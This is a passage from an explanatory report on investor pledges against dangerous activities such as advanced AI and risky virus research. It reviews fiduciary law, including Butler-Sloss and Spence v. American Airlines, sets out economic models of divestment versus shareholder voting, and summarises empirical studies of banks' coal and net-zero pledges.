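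Counting it would greatly change the calculation. Suppose the teachers' fund has a million members, who would together pay $10 million to prevent one death among them. If every investor refused, and this cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in 10,000, it would prevent 100 expected deaths a year among the members, worth $1 billion. If the fund's own refusal had 1% of this effect, it would prevent one expected death a year, worth $10 million, which is as much as the fund would give up. This leaves out the benefit to non-members, including future generations. But a pension fund's trustees usually can't count their members' lives like this, because their legal duty is mainly to look after their members' money.

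### How English courts have treated exclusions

Fiduciary duty requires loyalty, which rules out using clients' money for anyone else's aims, and prudence, which means investing with reasonable skill and care. In most countries, according to Gosling, fiduciaries may not sacrifice returns for a social goal unless their clients have clearly asked them to. They may avoid a company because they expect it to be a bad investment, as long as they believe this in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

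Kemp and colleagues say it is highly contested whether these duties prevent divestment. They cite scholars who think the law may even require some investing for social benefit, because returns depend on a healthy economy. Judges have given this view some support in England and much less in the United States.

The leading English case on charities is now the High Court's *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (2022). The trustees of two charities with about £64 million between them wanted to exclude investments that did not fit the Paris climate agreement. Both charities worked mainly to protect the environment and help people in need. Their investment manager estimated that the new policy would rule out about a fifth of the available investments, and the trustees expected the true figure to be much higher. They admitted they couldn't say how much the policy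 might cost.

An earlier case had left its legality unclear. In 1991 the Bishop of Oxford challenged the Church of England's investments in South Africa, and the judge said charity trustees should normally seek the highest commercially prudent return. He recognised exceptions, such as a cancer charity that refuses tobacco shares, but said trustees must not make moral statements at the charity's expense.

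In Butler-Sloss, Mr Justice Michael Green approved the new policy. He held that trustees who reasonably believe that an investment conflicts with their charity's purposes may choose whether to exclude it. They must weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the conflict against those of any financial harm, and they may count the loss of donors or reputation as part of that harm. If they do this properly, they have done their duty, even if a court would have decided differently. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a legal commentary, concludes that the ruling gives trustees more discretion than lawyers had thought they had.

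A charity that works to prevent pandemics could therefore refuse to invest in a company that makes viruses more transmissible. An opera charity would have a weaker case. Its trustees could argue that human extinction would end opera, but they would have to show that the conflict was likely enough to justify the cost. The judge also advised caution about purely moral decisions.

Pension trustees have less freedom, because their trusts exist to pay people money. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1985), trustees appointed by the miners' union had blocked a plan for the miners' pension scheme to invest more overseas and in coal's competitors. The judge held that they had to seek the best return for the members, with rare exceptions. In 2020 two Supreme Court judges approved a somewhat looser test, under which pension trustees may consider non-financial factors if they have good reason to think the members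 would agree and there is no significant risk of financial harm to the scheme.

### The American Airlines case

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers about 670,000 American retirement plans with roughly 90 million workers and retirees, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Fiduciaries must run these plans solely in the members' interest, and only to provide benefits and pay the plan's costs.

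Bryan Spence, an American Airlines pilot, sued the airline and the committee that ran its retirement plans, which held about $26 billion. The committee had hired BlackRock to manage some of this money, and Spence objected to BlackRock's support for environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals when it voted the plans' shares. Jones Day's *Increasing Scrutiny of ESG-Influenced Investing by ERISA Plans Has Implications for Stakeholders* (2025) notes that the plans did not offer ESG funds. The dispute was therefore about how BlackRock voted shares held in ordinary investments.

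In January 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* (2025), found that the airline and its committee had been disloyal because they let the airline's corporate interests and BlackRock's ESG aims influence the 401(k) plans. BlackRock was also one of the airline's largest shareholders and a significant lender to it, which made the committee's independence more doubtful. The court did not find them imprudent, because they had followed the industry's usual practice. Judge O'Connor wrote that ERISA doesn't let a fiduciary pursue a non-financial interest "no matter how noble it might view the aim", as PLANSPONSOR's *American Airlines Failed to Protect Workers' 401(k)s in ESG Case* reported.

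The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas awarded no damages in its final judgment of September 2025, because Spence had not proved that the plans lost money, but it issued a permanent injunction. The committee must certify every year that it and its managers pursue only investment goals "based on provable financial performance". The airline must also publish on its website whether it or any of the plans' managers belongs to groups such as the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, with links to what they signed. The committee's new independent members now have to examine the pledges of these plans' managers.

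In February 2026, the court in *Spence v. American Airlines* refused to reconsider its ruling, according to Martin, Amert and colleagues (2026). It let the airline meet the certification requirement by having its managers certify their own conduct, with an outside consultant to check. It also awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million in fees, which gives other lawyers a reason to bring similar lawsuits even when members have lost nothing. Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits* reported that some lawyers had expected the lack of damages to discourage such lawsuits.

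This is one trial court's ruling, and Martin and colleagues knew of no other court that had ruled on the substance. The case was about voting and conflicts of interest, so it does not settle whether a plan may exclude a company that it honestly considers a bad investment. Still, a plan under an injunction like this would struggle to use the universal-owner argument, because it would need to prove the financial benefit of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened and whose likelihood nobody knows.

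The rules may become stricter for every ERISA plan. A 2022 regulation let fiduciaries use ESG factors to choose between financially equal investments. By the end of June 2026, a proposed replacement had reached the White House for review, according to Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update*. The replacement might allow only financial considerations, according to PLANADVISER's *White House Reviews DOL's Alternate ESG Rule*. The House narrowly passed a bill with a similar standard in January 2026, but the Senate had not advanced it by July.

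### Who can sign

People who invest only their own money can sign any pledge they like. A bank has nearly as much freedom over its own lending, because its directors have wide discretion to decide what serves the company and could reasonably conclude that lending to a notorious borrower would damage the bank's reputation. An English charity can exclude investments that conflict with its purposes if its trustees weigh the cost, and they should preferably write down their reasons.

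A venture fund should get its clients' consent to a pledge, which is easiest before they commit their money. If the venture fund had written an AI exclusion into its partnership agreement before the teachers' pension fund put in $50 million, the pension fund could hardly complain about missed profits. If the venture fund pledges three years later, its limited partners may object that they agreed to something else. A manager of listed shares can offer a separate fund with exclusions, but can't safely impose them on clients who bought an ordinary index fund.

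English pension trustees need grounds for believing that their members would agree with an exclusion, and it must not carry a significant risk of financial harm. Excluding the 25 nuclear weapons companies would probably meet this test, since they are a small part of the stock market. Excluding every large company that develops advanced AI would be much harder to justify, because those companies are a large part of the market.

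American workplace plans under ERISA run the clearest legal risk, especially if they give a moral reason for an exclusion. Someone else's pledge may also put them at risk. JD Supra's *The Sound of Silence* warns that a court may treat fiduciaries as supporting a manager's ESG activity if they do nothing about it. If an American state ran the teachers' fund, the fund would be exempt from ERISA but would have to follow that state's own rules.

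A process pledge is safer than an exclusion for all of these investors, because a prudent investor would already examine a company's dangers before buying its shares.

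## Whether refusing money makes a dangerous activity harder to finance

Refusing to invest in a dangerous company may achieve nothing, because the company can get the money from somebody else. This problem, known as substitution, is the main reason to doubt that pledges change what companies build. Economists estimate that a company listed on a stock exchange pays only very slightly more for capital when some investors refuse to buy its shares. The effect is less certain for a start-up or a laboratory that needs a large sum from a few investors who understand its work.

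### From a refusal to a cancelled project

Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Financial Economics, describe how selling shares is supposed to hurt a company:

1. Investors who object to the company sell its shares.
2. The share price falls until other investors are willing to buy.
3. Buyers at the lower price earn more on each dollar, so the company has to offer a higher return when it next raises money. This return is its cost of capital.
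4. Some of the company's projects no longer earn enough to cover that cost, and it drops them.

Suppose a company's shares each pay $8 a year. Investors who want an 8% return will pay $100 for a share. If so many investors refuse to buy the shares that the remaining ones want a 10% return, the price falls to $80. The company then needs $80 million for a new virus laboratory. At $100 a share, it could have raised the money by selling 800,000 shares and paid their owners $6.4 million a year. At $80, it has to sell a million shares and pay $8 million a year. A laboratory that earns $7 million a year would have been worth building before the refusal but isn't worth building after it.

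Every step can fail. The objecting investors may quietly keep their shares, or the buyers may want only a tiny discount. The company may have enough profit to build the laboratory without selling any shares. In theory, its managers should still compare the laboratory's return with the 10% they would earn by buying back the company's cheap shares, but managers who badly want a laboratory may not.

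Finally, a laboratory that earns $30 million a year is worth building at either price. This is a serious problem for pledges about AI, because a developer that expects enormous profits can afford to pay investors a few percentage points more. A nuclear weapons contractor may not even bear the extra cost if the government buying the missile agrees to pay more for it.

Selling also changes who owns the company. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that investors who sell do so because they care about the harm, so the buyers probably care less. The company may then face less pressure from its shareholders.

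### How little a refusal costs a listed company

To estimate the fall in price, Berk and van Binsbergen compare two imaginary stock markets. In one, all investors simply want the best balance of return and risk. In the other, some of them refuse to hold "dirty" companies, and the rest must hold more of those companies' shares. Berk and van Binsbergen find that the refusal raises the dirty companies' cost of capital, relative to that of the others, by approximately:

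M × f × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²)

The letters here are slightly simpler than theirs:

- M is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares compared with a safe investment.
- f is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's total value.
- s is the share of investors' wealth that refuses to hold them.
- ρ is the correlation between the returns of the dirty companies and those of the others. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if their movements are unrelated.

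The term s/(1 − s) is the number of dollars held by investors who refuse to buy for each dollar held by investors who still will. The term 1 − ρ² is the fraction of the variance in the dirty shares' returns that the clean shares' returns don't explain. If the two groups' returns were perfectly correlated, an investor could swap one for the other without changing the risk, and would need no discount to buy the dirty shares.

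For the dirty group, Berk and van Binsbergen took the companies in a broad American share index that were missing from its socially responsible version, the FTSE4Good. These made up 27% of the market's value, and their correlation with the clean companies over five years was 0.93. Socially conscious funds held about 2% of the money in mutual funds, and the historical market premium was 6%. So the extra cost is:

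6% × 0.27 × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%

That is 0.45 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Berk and van Binsbergen give 0.44, probably because they rounded the correlation only when they printed it. A company that raised $1 billion would pay about $44,000 more a year, which is too little to make it cancel a project.

The effect grows slowly at first and then very fast, because each new refusal adds to the shares that need a buyer and removes a possible buyer:

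| Share of wealth that refuses | Extra cost of capital | Extra cost a year on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.44 basis points | $44,000 |
| 33% | 11 basis points | $1.1 million |
| 50% | 22 basis points | $2.2 million |
| 82% | 100 basis points | $10 million |
| 90% | 197 basis points | $20 million |

The 33% in the second row is the highest estimate of socially conscious investing that Berk and van Binsbergen found, and it came from industry groups that promote such investing. The approximation reaches a full percentage point at about 82%. The full model requires 84%, according to *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* (Powell, 2026), a review of recent research.

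Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at real companies and found that when one joined the FTSE4Good index, its share price rose by about 0.24%, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence that refusing to invest has no effect because, as Powell notes, they accept that a test like theirs has almost a 50% chance of getting even the direction wrong. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the model.

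Divestment has more effect in other models. In Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor's *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium*, investors' tastes shift real investment towards green companies, though how much depends on the amount of money held by investors with those tastes. In *Impact Trickles Down*, Chang and Hong (2026) argue that studies of single companies miss part of the effect. In their model, when harm grows with output, the most productive companies outbid the rest for investors who care only about profit. Investors who object leave those companies, apparently without result, but the effects spread to less productive ones. If this is right, exclusion pledges do more good across an industry than they seem to, but they may do least at the leading companies. That would be unfortunate for AI, because the leading developers are the most likely to build the most dangerous models first.

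The formula also has an awkward consequence for narrow pledges. A small f means a small effect, because the rest of the market can easily absorb a few unwanted companies. The 25 nuclear weapons companies make up only a small part of the stock market. Their shares may also move less closely with other shares, and more violently, and both of these increase the effect. (The full formula multiplies the result by the variance of the dirty shares relative to the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen set this ratio to about 1.)

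Suppose a group of companies makes up 1% of the market, and its returns are twice as volatile as the market's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them. If investors holding 2% of all wealth refused to invest in the group, its cost of capital would rise by 0.37 basis points. In the Jefferies survey, 38% of fund managers barred stakes in nuclear weapons makers. Even if those managers controlled 38% of all wealth, the increase would be only 11 basis points.

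### Selling the shares or using the votes

Economists call selling or refusing to fund "exit", and staying invested to change the company through votes or talks "voice". *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where each company can pay a fixed cost to stop doing harm. Society gains when a company does this if the harm is greater than the cost. Investors in the model care about other people to differing degrees, so one might value a dollar's benefit to a stranger at ten cents and another at nothing.

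They illustrate voice with a decision by the chemical company DuPont in 1984. DuPont could burn a toxic waste called PFOA for $19 million or release it into the Ohio River, where it would do an estimated $350 million of harm. It chose the river. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so burning the waste would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have wanted to burn it only if they valued a stranger's dollar at more than about a cent. (Broccardo and colleagues stress that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.)

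A small investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would own about one hundred-millionth of DuPont and lose only 19 cents. Almost anyone who cares about other people at all would give up 19 cents to spare them a net loss of $331 million. So if most investors care even slightly about others, and the vote is binding, voice produces the best result for society. The vote also makes shareholders who opposed the change pay their part, much as a tax does.

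Exit is weaker than voice because selfish investors buy the shares that others refuse. If half the investors in the model refuse dirty companies, fewer than half of the companies become clean. Refusing also costs each investor more relative to the good it does. If every company faced DuPont's choice, investors would refuse to hold dirty shares only if some of them were willing to give up 19 cents to save others about $4.70. With voice, they need only be willing to give up 19 cents to save others $331 million.

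Exit works better than voice when most investors are completely selfish. The selfish investors would win every vote, so voice would achieve nothing. A committed minority could still refuse to hold the shares, which might push some companies to change, but never all of them.

Exit can also make society worse off. Suppose a company would have to spend $20 million to prevent $18 million of harm. Shareholders who counted both figures would vote against it. But when many investors have already left, one more departure can push companies into spending the money, and it costs the departing investor less than $20 million for each company that changes. Investors who care about strangers nearly as much as about themselves may think this worthwhile, and in some versions of the model enough of them leave to cause the wasteful spending.

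That danger seems minor for catastrophic risks, where the possible harm is so large. Suppose that delaying an AI model for more testing would cost its developer $500 million and reduce by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people. The delay would save 1,000 lives on average. The small investor who owns one hundred-millionth of the company would bear $5 of the cost, so voice looks like a very cheap way to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

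The model assumes everybody knows how much harm the company does, but AI developers and their shareholders disagree about whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or practically zero. A shareholder who thinks it is zero will vote to keep the $500 million. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that managers probably know more about such trade-offs than investors do and may not share investors' aims. They also expect founders to protect themselves against this kind of vote, for example by issuing shares with unequal voting rights. A bidder who cares only about profit can also buy a company that has become clean and make it dirty again, although American takeover defences have made this harder.

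An investor who sells every share to keep an exclusion pledge gives up the right to vote on how the company is run, usually for a tiny effect on its cost of capital. In an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk recommended buying into such companies instead, because investors can often replace the managers without owning a majority of the shares. But this advice is of little use to small investors in a company whose founders control the votes.

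Exit also attracts more publicity than a shareholder vote. A vote makes the news perhaps twice, when it is announced and when it is counted, while a divestment campaign makes the news every time a famous institution joins. Broccardo and colleagues think this publicity can change people's values and put pressure even on selfish investors. Their model leaves that effect out, so it probably underestimates what exit can do. They add that the campaigns that succeed this way won't necessarily have good aims.

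In their model, investors may also need to pledge their refusal in advance. Once companies have become clean to keep their investors, each investor would gain by switching back to the dirty companies, whose shares cost the same and earn more. If companies expect this, they have no reason to change. A pledge helps only if outsiders can see whether the investor keeps it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund regularly publishes all its holdings, so anyone can check. A venture fund that hides its investments can't influence companies in this way, even if it is sincere.

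### When expensive money makes a company worse

Hartzmark and Shue (2026) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that even if investors could raise the cost of capital for dirty companies, doing so can make those companies dirtier. Clean production usually requires new equipment, which costs a lot now and pays off over many years, while the old methods bring in cash right away. A company that has to pay more for capital gives less weight to distant profits.

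Hartzmark and Shue show this with a standard formula for the value of a project that pays out for ever:

value = C/(r − g)

A project is worth C/(r − g), where C is the cash it brings in next year, r is the cost of capital and g is the rate at which the cash grows. For example, a dirty project might pay $8 million every year, while a clean one pays $4 million next year and 4% more each year after that. If capital costs 8%, both are worth $100 million. If it costs 10%, the dirty project is worth $80 million and the clean one about $67 million, so the higher cost of capital pushes a company choosing between them towards the dirty one.

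A study of American companies from 2002 to 2020 found that the fifth with the highest greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue polluted more per dollar when their capital became more expensive. The cleanest fifth hardly changed, because they had so little to cut. Travelers, an insurer, emitted 33,477 tonnes in 2021, while the building materials supplier Martin Marietta emitted about 5.1 million. If cheap capital helped Travelers eliminate its emissions, the reduction would be less than 1% of what Martin Marietta emitted.

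The measured effect is small, however. Powell reports that when a dirty company's cost of capital rose by a full percentage point, it emitted 6.2 more tonnes per million dollars of sales. The dirty company in Hartzmark and Shue's worked example emits 1,309 tonnes per million, so the increase is about 0.5%.

In that example, a dirty and a clean company each have sales of $35 billion, and investors make the dirty one pay one percentage point more for capital. If the two are in different industries, total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes, because customers who need cement can't buy software instead, so the dirty company sells nearly as much as before. If they are in the same industry, customers switch to the cleaner producer and emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes. Either change is less than 0.2% of the dirty company's emissions, which are about 46 million tonnes.

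Hartzmark and Shue's objection to divestment and Berk and van Binsbergen's weaken each other, because a pledge that hardly affects the cost of capital can't do much damage by raising it. If refusal raises the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, Hartzmark and Shue's estimate implies about 0.03 extra tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales, which is negligible.

Hartzmark and Shue measure emissions per unit of output. They accept that a large enough increase in the cost of capital would shrink a company and eventually close it, ending its emissions. So their objection does not apply to investors who want less of the activity and accept the loss of what it produces. For example, an investor who wants nobody to make pandemic viruses more transmissible would be glad if a laboratory doing that work ran out of money.

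The objection is stronger if the investor wants the work to continue, but more safely. An AI developer that is short of cash may cut its safety tests and release its model early, since testing costs money and delays revenue. A virus laboratory may put off replacing its air filters. Nobody can infer the size of these effects from data on greenhouse gases, but polluting companies face much the same choice between cash now and safety later. A pledge that only partly succeeds could therefore be worse than none if the developer kept working but spent less on safety.

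Investors could encourage dirty companies to improve by offering them cheaper capital if they do. Hartzmark and Shue find that sustainable funds have instead mostly rewarded large percentage cuts in emissions at companies that were already clean. An investor in AI could avoid that mistake by attaching conditions to its funding, such as releasing the second half only after the developer has completed its safety tests.

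### When only a few investors can supply the money

Berk and van Binsbergen's formula describes investors who can swap one listed share for another in seconds. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that some would hold more dirty shares "for almost no inducement". A venture fund that buys part of a start-up can't sell its stake so easily, and it may need weeks to judge the technology. The same is true of a bank that makes a large loan for a new factory. These are also primary market deals, so an investor who refuses withholds money from the company itself.

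Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusal does much even here, because plenty of other investors will fund any project that looks profitable. But their formula doesn't show that other investors are always available. They would rather socially conscious investors fund useful projects that nobody else would. Broccardo and colleagues cite a literature review that found investors' exit had little lasting effect on the prices of listed shares, but concluded that exit from other kinds of investment can affect a company's value and cost of capital.

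When there are few investors, a refusal can reduce the amount of money available as well as raise its price. Suppose a company needs $5 billion for a factory, and only ten banks would consider lending to it, at most $1 billion each. If five banks refuse, the other five can still supply the whole sum. If a sixth refuses, the company is $1 billion short and may have to abandon the factory. Because the first five refusals achieve nothing without the sixth, this favours a threshold pledge, which takes effect only once a stated number or share of investors has signed.

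Making investment more expensive may change very little by itself. In the example of the AI start-up that wants $20 million, the founders might expect to give up 10% of the company. If every fund but one has pledged to refuse, the remaining fund can demand 20%. The founders then own less of the company, but the start-up still has $20 million to spend on the same model. Its plans change only if the money doesn't come, comes too late, or comes with conditions.

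Refused money is easiest to replace when a wealthy funder has its own reasons to invest. A state fund may want AI or weapons for national security and accept a return that a pension fund would reject. A rich parent company can fund a laboratory from the profits of its other businesses without asking outside investors, as the parents of some of the largest AI developers can. Foreign investors may never have heard of the pledge, or may see it as a chance to buy cheaply. A company with a good credit rating and published accounts can also find new lenders more easily, because they can assess it quickly.

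A company can also sell the dangerous part of its business to an owner who attracts less attention. Powell describes a study by Duchin, Gao and Xu of 888 sales involving 1,105 American industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. After the sale, the plants released at least as much toxic pollution as comparable plants that had kept their owners, while the sellers' environmental ratings rose sharply. A biotechnology company could sell a risky virus programme in the same way. Its investors would technically have kept an exclusion pledge, but the experiments would continue under a new owner.

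Replacing a lender is harder when the loan requires special knowledge. If only three banks understand how to finance a certain kind of plant, a fourth would have to hire experts before it could lend, and it might not think one loan worth the trouble. A bank that has lent to a company for 20 years is also hard to replace, because it knows things about the company that other lenders don't. If it suddenly stops lending, the others may suspect a hidden financial problem, although a public pledge partly removes this suspicion by giving them an innocent explanation. Finding new investors also takes time, and a start-up with three months' cash left may not survive a six-month search.

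The size of the sum affects how easily another funder can replace one who refuses. The researcher who synthesised horsepox needed so little money that almost any funder could have provided it. The largest AI projects cost billions of dollars, which rules out most venture funds and many banks as substitutes. But the investors who can still provide that much include governments and the biggest technology companies, which have strong reasons of their own to want the technology.

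## What past financing pledges changed

When banks promised to stop financing coal, coal companies borrowed less and closed some power stations early. Banks that promised to bring their whole loan portfolio to net-zero emissions, however, kept lending much like banks that had promised nothing. Each finding comes from a detailed study, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have overturned either.

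### Banks that stopped funding coal

Coal is a favourable case for a pledge because mines and power stations are expensive to build and their owners raise much of the money through banks. *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies* (Green and Vallee, 2025) examines what happened when many of those banks began to refuse financing. The January 2024 working paper covers 82 banks that published coal policies between 2014 and 2021, and 486 coal companies that own about three-quarters of the world's coal production and coal-fired capacity.

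The policies varied greatly, so Green and Vallee scored each one's strength as the share of 14 hypothetical financing requests that it forbids. The requests included a loan for a new coal power station and a general loan to a mining company that was already a customer. The Japanese bank MUFG, which mainly ruled out new coal power stations, scored 0.14. Barclays, which also planned to phase out general loans to companies that earn much of their revenue from coal, scored 0.93. In 2020, 73% of the banks with a policy would have refused to finance a new power station for a new customer, but only 15% would have refused a general loan to an existing mining customer that earned a fifth or more of its revenue from coal.

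A coal company may borrow less because it doesn't want to build anything. To separate this from the effect of the banks' policies, Green and Vallee used a shift-share design, which gives each company an exposure score based on which banks financed it before the policies existed. They multiplied each bank's share of the company's past financing by the strength of that bank's later policy, then added up the results.

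Suppose two coal companies of similar size in the same country used the same two banks between 2009 and 2013. The first got 80% of its financing from a bank that later adopted a policy of strength 0.9, and the rest from a bank that never adopted one. Its exposure is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second got 10% from the stricter bank, so its exposure is 0.09. Weak demand for coal in that country should hurt both companies. If the first company's borrowing falls more than the second's, its earlier reliance on the stricter bank is a likely reason.

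In the working paper, a company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies) borrowed about 20% less each year. Green and Vallee lowered this estimate to about 15% in a September 2024 presentation. Both figures are rough, and the working paper's margin of error runs from about 3% to 34%. Small companies and those heavily dependent on coal lost the most. Exposed companies were also more likely to go a whole year without borrowing, which suggests that they couldn't find willing lenders, rather than just paying slightly more.

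Some past financing pledges led to power station closures. After 2015, a plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed to these policies was 41% more likely to close in any given year. For example, a 2% chance of closing would rise to about 2.8%. The exposure score did not predict closures before 2015, when the policies were not yet in force.

Green and Vallee found no clear sign that exposed companies replaced the lost money by borrowing from other banks or selling shares, although their later presentation shows a weak increase in borrowing from non-bank lenders. One of their examples shows more substitution. When the American coal producer CONSOL Energy renewed a $400 million credit line, nine banks, including Citibank and JPMorgan Chase, withdrew about $280 million. Other banks added about $140 million, most of it from five new lenders such as City National Bank of West Virginia.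 This replaced half of the lost money and left CONSOL with about $140 million less to draw on.

Green and Vallee estimated in their working paper that the early closures had prevented about one gigaton (a billion tonnes) of greenhouse gas emissions by 2022. They called this an upper limit, because other power stations had to replace the lost electricity, and suggested halving it to be conservative. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigatons, roughly what 12 million petrol cars emit over their lifetimes.

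The working paper also projected savings of 15 gigatons by 2050, but only if the banks keep their policies, which is uncertain. TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025), from a research group at the London School of Economics, reports that banks had made little progress on climate or weakened their efforts. None of the banks it assessed had promised to end all financing for new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity.

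The main result also depends heavily on ten banks, which account for about 88% of the weight in the estimate. The Dutch bank ING alone accounts for 37%, so the estimate could be too high if ING's coal customers were in trouble for some other reason.

### Banks that promised net zero

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which closed in October 2025, pledged to bring their lending and investments into line with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set 2030 targets for the most polluting industries they financed. By 2024, banks with about 41% of the world's banking assets had made net-zero commitments.

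Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) tested whether joining the alliance changed what a bank did in *Business as Usual*. They used the European Central Bank's credit register, which records loans to euro-area companies that owe a bank more than €25,000. Their data cover 2018 to 2023 and include 331 banking groups, 34 of which had joined. They also used data on the banks' worldwide lending, because most of the banks' loans to mining and fossil fuel companies go outside the euro area.

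To test whether joining the alliance changed banks' lending, Sastry and colleagues measured how each member's lending to its targeted industries changed relative to its other lending, and compared this with the change at banks outside the alliance. Suppose a member sets a target for steel and appears to keep its promise, lending steelmakers 20% less while its other lending stays the same. If banks that never joined also cut their steel lending by 20%, joining made no difference. In the strictest version of the test, the researchers compared loans from both kinds of bank to the same company in the same year.

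An early version of the study by Sastry and colleagues found that members had cut credit to targeted industries by about 20%, but that other banks had cut it just as much. A member could truthfully have advertised the 20% cut as progress towards its target.

The 2024 version found no sign that joining reduced lending to the targeted industries, and it rules out a cut of more than 2.7% relative to other banks. Members were about three percentage points more likely to start lending to a new customer in those industries. They did not charge such customers noticeably more. The results rule out an increase of more than 0.05 percentage points, compared with the average of about 2.9% that companies in the targeted industries paid. Lending for renewable power projects grew a little faster at members than at other banks, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

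Banks often say they would rather help a polluting customer improve than abandon it. Sastry and colleagues found no evidence that they do, but these tests were weaker. Companies were no more likely to set a climate target after their main bank joined, but fewer than 200 of the more than one million companies in the data had an officially validated target by 2023. Among the 844 companies with emissions records in the European Union's carbon market, the researchers found no significant change in emissions, though the data are consistent with a fall of up to about 7%.

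The study ends in 2023, only two years after the alliance began and seven years before the deadline for its members' first targets. Verner noted in MIT Sloan's *Banks’ climate pledges don’t add up to change, research finds* that banks can change their lending very quickly. Banks that had done little by 2023 could therefore still meet their 2030 targets, although a bank that intended to meet them would probably have started by then.

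Rachedi (2025), an economist who discussed *Business as Usual* at a Bank of Spain conference, suggested another reading of the result. Mining's share of lending fell at both member and non-member banks, so banks outside the alliance may have been cutting back too. In that case, members reduced their polluting loans but would have done so without the pledge. The comparison would also miss any influence the alliance had on banks that never joined. Rachedi added that members were about ten times as large as other banks, so the upheavals of 2020 may have affected the two groups differently.

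### Why banks sign

Members' ESG ratings rose by about 0.6 points out of 10 after they joined. But Sastry and colleagues compared these ratings only with the members' own earlier ratings, so banks that didn't join may have seen some of the same rise.

Morse and Sastry (2024), in *The Economics of Net Zero Banking*, review why a bank that cares only about profit might make such a commitment. Loans to polluters may become riskier if new laws make their mines or power stations worthless. A bank that understands clean technology may earn better margins financing it and win customers who will need large loans for years. A bank may also want to prepare for rules that regulators could impose later.

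A bank with these motives has no reason to drop an oil company that reliably repays its loans. It may even lend more to polluters at first. If a steelmaker borrows to replace a coal furnace with an electric one, the loan counts as extra lending to a dirty industry years before emissions fall. Morse and Sastry point out that this makes an honest transition loan hard to distinguish from greenwashing, in which a bank pretends to be green. In a summary for a Harvard law forum, they add that banks without commitments are also pursuing low-emission investments, which may be why joining the alliance made so little difference.

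### Why the two results differ

The coal policies were exclusion pledges about one industry, and the net-zero commitments were target pledges about nearly everything a bank finances. Three other studies, which Morse and Sastry also review, help to show which differences mattered:

- Haushalter, Henry and Iliev studied American banks that had promised to limit lending for mountaintop removal, a method of coal mining that blasts away the summit to reach the coal.
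- Kacperczyk and Peydró studied banks that had set climate targets through the Science Based Targets initiative, a body that checks such targets.
- Sachdeva and colleagues studied Operation Choke Point, in which the US Department of Justice pressed some banks to drop businesses with a high risk of fraud or money laundering. This was government pressure, not a pledge, but it shows what happens when only some banks withdraw.

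| What banks undertook | Did they lend less than other banks? | What happened to borrowers? |
|---|---|---|
| To refuse specified kinds of coal finance | Yes | They borrowed less and closed plants earlier |
| To limit finance for mountaintop removal | Larger banks did, but the average bank did not | No effect found |
| To meet broad climate targets | Yes, to high-emission companies | They borrowed less from these banks, but their emissions did not fall |
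| To reach net zero by 2050 | No | No detectable change |
| To drop high-risk businesses, under government pressure | Yes | They borrowed from other banks on similar terms |

The wording of the pledge probably matters. Unlike a net-zero target, Barclays' rule about coal revenue forbids particular loans. Green and Vallee conclude that commitments must be precise and verifiable to work. But the mountaintop removal study shows that banks can ignore an exclusion, and Kacperczyk and Peydró's study shows that a broad target can change lending.

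To compare coal policies with broad climate targets, Green and Vallee added each company's exposure to banks with broad targets to their calculation. The estimated effect of the coal policies hardly changed. The estimate for the broad targets was too imprecise to show whether they had an effect of their own.

A broad pledge also gives a bank easier ways to comply, such as lending more to clean companies. This improves the average for its portfolio but does nothing to close a coal plant. Green and Vallee say this partly explains why Kacperczyk and Peydró found that lending changed but polluters' emissions did not fall.

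The two main studies also measured different things, so both could be right about the same bank. Sastry and colleagues counted coal, oil, gas and metal ores together as "mining", so a bank could have swapped coal customers for oil producers without changing that total. Some banks had given up coal before the alliance existed. ING, the most influential bank in Green and Vallee's estimate, joined the alliance in August 2021, and any coal lending it had already stopped would not count as an effect of joining.

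The number of other lenders explains what happens to borrowers after banks refuse them, but not whether banks refuse. The banks with coal policies had previously provided about 60% of the coal industry's debt financing, so their customers had fewer other lenders to turn to. In Operation Choke Point, far fewer banks withdrew, and the borrowers found other lenders. The alliance's members did more than 60% of all bank lending in Europe and could probably have left polluting companies seriously short of money, but they never tried to.

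Differences in the kinds of banks that signed don't explain much of the gap either, because large banks were more likely to make both kinds of promise. But the alliance's members had more to lose by acting on their promise. They devoted 1.4% of their worldwide lending to mining, compared with 0.5% at other banks, and they tended to set targets in the industries where they already lent most.

Coal, by contrast, was becoming easy to give up. An index of American coal companies' shares fell by more than 90% between 2011 and 2017, according to Wells Fargo's policy, which Green and Vallee reproduce. A bank might have stopped lending to coal companies for that reason and then presented the decision as a climate policy.

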